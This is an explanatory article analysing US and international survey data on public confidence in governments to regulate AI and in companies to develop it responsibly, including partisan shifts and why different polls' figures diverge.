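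Federal AI policy has been largely voluntary since Pew's February interviews. Around the start of October, Trump announced that several major AI developers had agreed to safety principles that include independent audits, but the agreements specified no consequences for breaking them, according to 商傳媒. Trump has opposed slowing AI development, citing competition with China. As of early October 2026, Congress had not passed a law regulating AI.

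## Do Americans trust AI companies more than their government, and why do the figures differ?

Americans have somewhat more confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly than in the government to regulate it effectively, but most lack confidence in both. The table shows the percentage of respondents who gave each answer, as reported by Gottfried and colleagues.

| Answer | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
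|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Quite a bit | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Some | 22 | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| Not too much | 41 | 41 | 39 | 38 |
| None | 21 | 26 | 20 | 21 |
| Not sure | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| **At least some** | **29** | **25** | **32** | **33** |
| **Lack of confidence** | **62** | **67** | **59** | **59** |

Fewer than one in ten Americans have more than "some" confidence in either AI companies or the government. Opinion of companies hardly changed between the two surveys. Lack of confidence in the government rose by five points, and the net increase was entirely in the share answering "none".

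The same people rated AI companies and the government, so the margin of error for the gap between the two ratings is roughly two points. The 8-point gap in 2026 is well beyond that, and the 3-point gap in 2024 is small but probably real.

### Companies and the two parties

The stable 59% for companies conceals opposite changes in the two parties, which Gottfried and colleagues report alongside the larger changes for the government.

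| Lack of confidence | Government, 2024 | Companies, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 70 | 60 | 61 | 53 |
| Democrats | 54 | 59 | 74 | 65 |

Republicans had more confidence in companies than in the government in both 2024 and 2026. Democrats had slightly more confidence in the government in 2024, when Biden was president, but clearly more in companies by 2026. Companies' national lead grew because Democrats lost confidence in the government much faster than in companies.

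Pew didn't ask why opinions of companies had divided along party lines. Democrats may have come to associate the companies with the Trump administration, or they may expect companies to behave worse when nobody regulates them. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Utah teacher who expressed the second concern, complaining that the government would let companies "do whatever they want". But that is one person's view, and it doesn't explain why Republicans gained confidence in companies.

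### What AI experts think

In 2024, Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI data from a Stanford University institute, these experts had written papers for or presented at AI-related conferences in 2023 or 2024, and they told Pew that their work or research related to AI. This method excludes engineers who neither publish nor speak at conferences, so the results don't represent everyone who works on AI.

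These experts doubted the government and companies about equally. McClain and colleagues report that 53% lacked confidence in the government, compared with 62% of the public, and 55% lacked confidence in companies, compared with 59% of the public.

Experts' opinions of companies depended heavily on where they worked. Among those at colleges and universities, 60% lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. The two groups had similar views of the government. Experts in industry may know more about the precautions their employers take, or may be inclined to defend their employers. People who distrust companies may also prefer to work at universities. Whatever the reason, a sample with more industry experts would have shown more confidence in companies.

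### Two different tasks

Pew asked whether the government would regulate AI "effectively" and whether companies would develop and use it "responsibly". The first question is largely about ability and the second more about conduct, so someone could expect most companies to behave decently and still think Congress too slow to write good rules. "U.S. companies" also includes banks and hospital chains that use AI, and people may trust those more than the firms building the most powerful models.

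The 8-point gap therefore doesn't mean that Americans would rather leave AI to companies. Navigator Research compared possible regulators in October 2026 and found that people most trusted independent experts from outside the government and the AI industry. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reported for Pew in December that few Americans are confident that tech company leaders will act in the public's best interests. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) also described a University of Southern California survey in which distrust of Big Tech crossed party lines.

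### Why 44% in one survey and 25% to 29% in the others?

In March 2025, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. When Pew asked about confidence in the US government to do so, 29% in August 2024 and 25% in February 2026 had at least some. All three figures include everyone who answered "some" or better, so different cutoffs don't explain the gap.

#### The date

Changing opinions probably explain only a small part of the gap, because support would have had to rise by 15 points in seven months and then fall by 19 in the next eleven. Such a large change is especially hard to believe among Republicans. In March 2025, 38% of them distrusted the United States to regulate AI. In February 2026, with the same president in office, 61% lacked confidence in the government to do it. Yet their general trust in the federal government rose from 20% to 26% between February and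 September 2025.

Among Democrats, the corresponding figures on AI were 56% and 74%. Some of that difference may be a real change, because their general trust in the government fell from 15% to 9% over the same months.

The market research company Ipsos also surveyed Americans between March 21 and April 4, 2025, a period that covers the whole week of Pew's March survey. In Ipsos (2025), 31% of Americans agreed with the statement "I trust the government of ... to regulate AI responsibly", while 58% disagreed. The share who agreed differs from Pew's figure by 13 points, even though the surveys overlapped.

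#### A country or its government

The figures most plausibly differ because Pew named the country in one question and the government in the other. "The United States" can bring to mind courts, universities and companies, and may appeal to patriotism. "The U.S. government" refers to an institution that only 17% of Americans trusted in September 2025 to do what is right always or most of the time.

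The Hungarian results offer some support for this explanation. In Pew's survey, 56% of Hungarians trusted Hungary to regulate AI, while in Ipsos's survey only 33% trusted the government of Hungary to do so. The surveys also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

Naming the government doesn't always produce results as low as those of Pew's confidence question. The Fox News poll of June 2025 asked registered voters about their confidence in the government, and 38% had at least some, which is closer to Pew's 44% than to its 25% or 29%.

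#### The surrounding questions

In March 2025, Americans also rated China and the EU. Only 13% trusted China, so the United States may have looked better by comparison. The confidence question, by contrast, was part of a survey about AI. Pew's topline for February 2026 lists it after questions on whether AI is advancing too quickly (63% thought so) and whether it will make personal information less secure (71%). Thinking about these problems first may have made people more critical of the government.

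#### The answer scale and the word "trust"

The number of answer options is unlikely to explain why the figures differ. The trust question has two favorable options and two unfavorable ones, while the confidence question has five, with "some" in the middle. Undecided people often choose the middle option, which should raise the share with at least some confidence, yet that share is lower than the share expressing trust.

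"Trust" and "confidence" are close in meaning, though people may trust a government because they think it means well but have little confidence that it will succeed. Pew asked about regulating AI "effectively" in both cases, which should bring the two meanings closer.

#### How to find out

A split-sample experiment could separate most of these causes. Pew would randomly assign people to versions of the question that varied whether it named the country or the government, whether it said "trust" or "confidence", whether it offered four levels or five, and whether people also rated China and the EU. That makes 16 versions. With 5,000 respondents, about 2,500 would see "the United States" and 2,500 "the U.S. government". The margin of error for the difference between them would be about three points, small enough to estimate how much of a 15-to-19-point gap comes from that wording.

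There is no known published experiment of this kind. Pew could easily run one with its usual methods, since it already splits its samples for other purposes. In February 2026, for example, it asked half its respondents whether they used the chatbot Claude and the other half whether they used Gemini. Pew can't randomize the date, but it could repeat the trust question in the same wording to see how opinion changes.

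For now, the 44% figure is right for comparing Americans with people in other countries, and the confidence figures are right for tracking American opinion over time.

### Does the United States have the lowest trust in the world?

Stanford HAI reports that Americans had the lowest trust in their own government to regulate AI responsibly "of any country surveyed", at 31%. The figure comes from the Ipsos survey described above, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. The AI Index also gives Pew's 44% and describes it as trust in the government, so it contains two quite different figures for what seems to be the same thing.

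In Pew's survey, the United States ranks twentieth of 25, ahead of Japan, Italy, Brazil, Argentina and Greece. Ipsos didn't survey Greece, which had the lowest trust in Pew's results. Last place is uncertain even in the Ipsos results, where Japan had 32% and Hungary 33%. Ipsos puts the precision of its polls at plus or minus 3.5 points for 1,000 people, about the size of its American sample, and 5 points for 500, about the size of its Hungarian sample.

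The two surveys have 21 countries in common. The table shows some of the largest differences, along with the United States and Japan.

| Country | Pew: trust own country | Ipsos: trust own government | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 64 | 40 | −24 |
| Hungary | 56 | 33 | −23 |
| Germany | 70 | 49 | −21 |
| United States | 44 | 31 | −13 |
| Japan | 41 | 32 | −9 |
| Brazil | 36 | 48 | +12 |
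| Italy | 37 | 50 | +13 |
| Argentina | 33 | 61 | +28 |

Trust was lower in the Ipsos survey in 14 of the 21 countries, so the lower American figure is not unusual. The United States falls to the bottom mainly because Italy, Brazil and Argentina, which rank below it in Pew's survey, have much higher trust in the Ipsos survey.

Different samples may explain part of the difference. Pew's interviewers went door to door in Argentina and Brazil, while Ipsos surveyed people online. Ipsos warns that its Brazilian respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. But it considers its Argentine and Italian samples representative of adults under 75, and it also found higher trust than Pew in those countries, by 28 points in Argentina and 13 in Italy.

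The question format could also matter. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, and this tendency may be stronger in some countries than in others. Pew avoided the problem by asking how much trust people had. Neither survey gives a definitive world ranking. The evidence shows only that the United States ranked lowest of the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey, about level with Japan and Hungary.

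### Governments and companies in other countries

Pew didn't ask about companies in its 25-country survey, but Ipsos did in its own. On average across the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly and 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The tasks differ here too, since protecting data is narrower than developing AI responsibly.

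More people trusted the government than companies in 23 countries, while more trusted companies in five. The two were equal in Thailand and Peru. The United States was one of the five, with 33% trusting companies and 31% the government, which is effectively a tie. Companies had a large lead only in Hungary, with 55% against 33%. In Canada, 40% trusted the government and 30% companies, and in Sweden the figures were 46% and 29%. Americans' trust in companies is low by international standards, but unlike Canadians and Swedes, they trust their government no more than they trust companies.

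### Low confidence is not opposition to regulation

A person can lack confidence in the government because it regulates too much, because it regulates too little, or because its rules don't work. Pew's August 2024 survey suggests that many Americans lacked confidence for the second reason. Among Republicans, 55% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, and 70% lacked confidence in the government, so at least 25% held both views (55 + 70 − 100). By the same calculation, at least 18% of Democrats held both. The AI experts also worried more often about too little regulation than too much.

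*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a more recent survey of 1,330 adult citizens, which began on February 17, 2026, the same day as Pew's. In it, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount, and 8% too much. Because 67% in Pew's survey lacked confidence in the government, at least roughly a third of Americans must have both lacked confidence and wanted more regulation. In Annenberg's survey, 52% also wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead.

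Demand for regulation seems to have grown since then. In October 2026, Navigator Research found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. In the AP-NORC poll reported that month by Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

However, the size of the majority depends on the question. In a 2025 survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an American polling project, 41% thought federal regulation would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far, according to Stanford HAI. About a third were not sure, twice the 16% who were unsure in Pew's 2024 survey. Support can also fall when a question presents regulation as a trade-off. Ipsos and Google asked people in 21 countries whether it was more important to advance science, medicine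 and other fields through AI or to protect industries through regulation, and 58% chose advances while 41% chose protection. Protecting industries is only one purpose of regulation, so someone who chose advances could still want strict safety rules.
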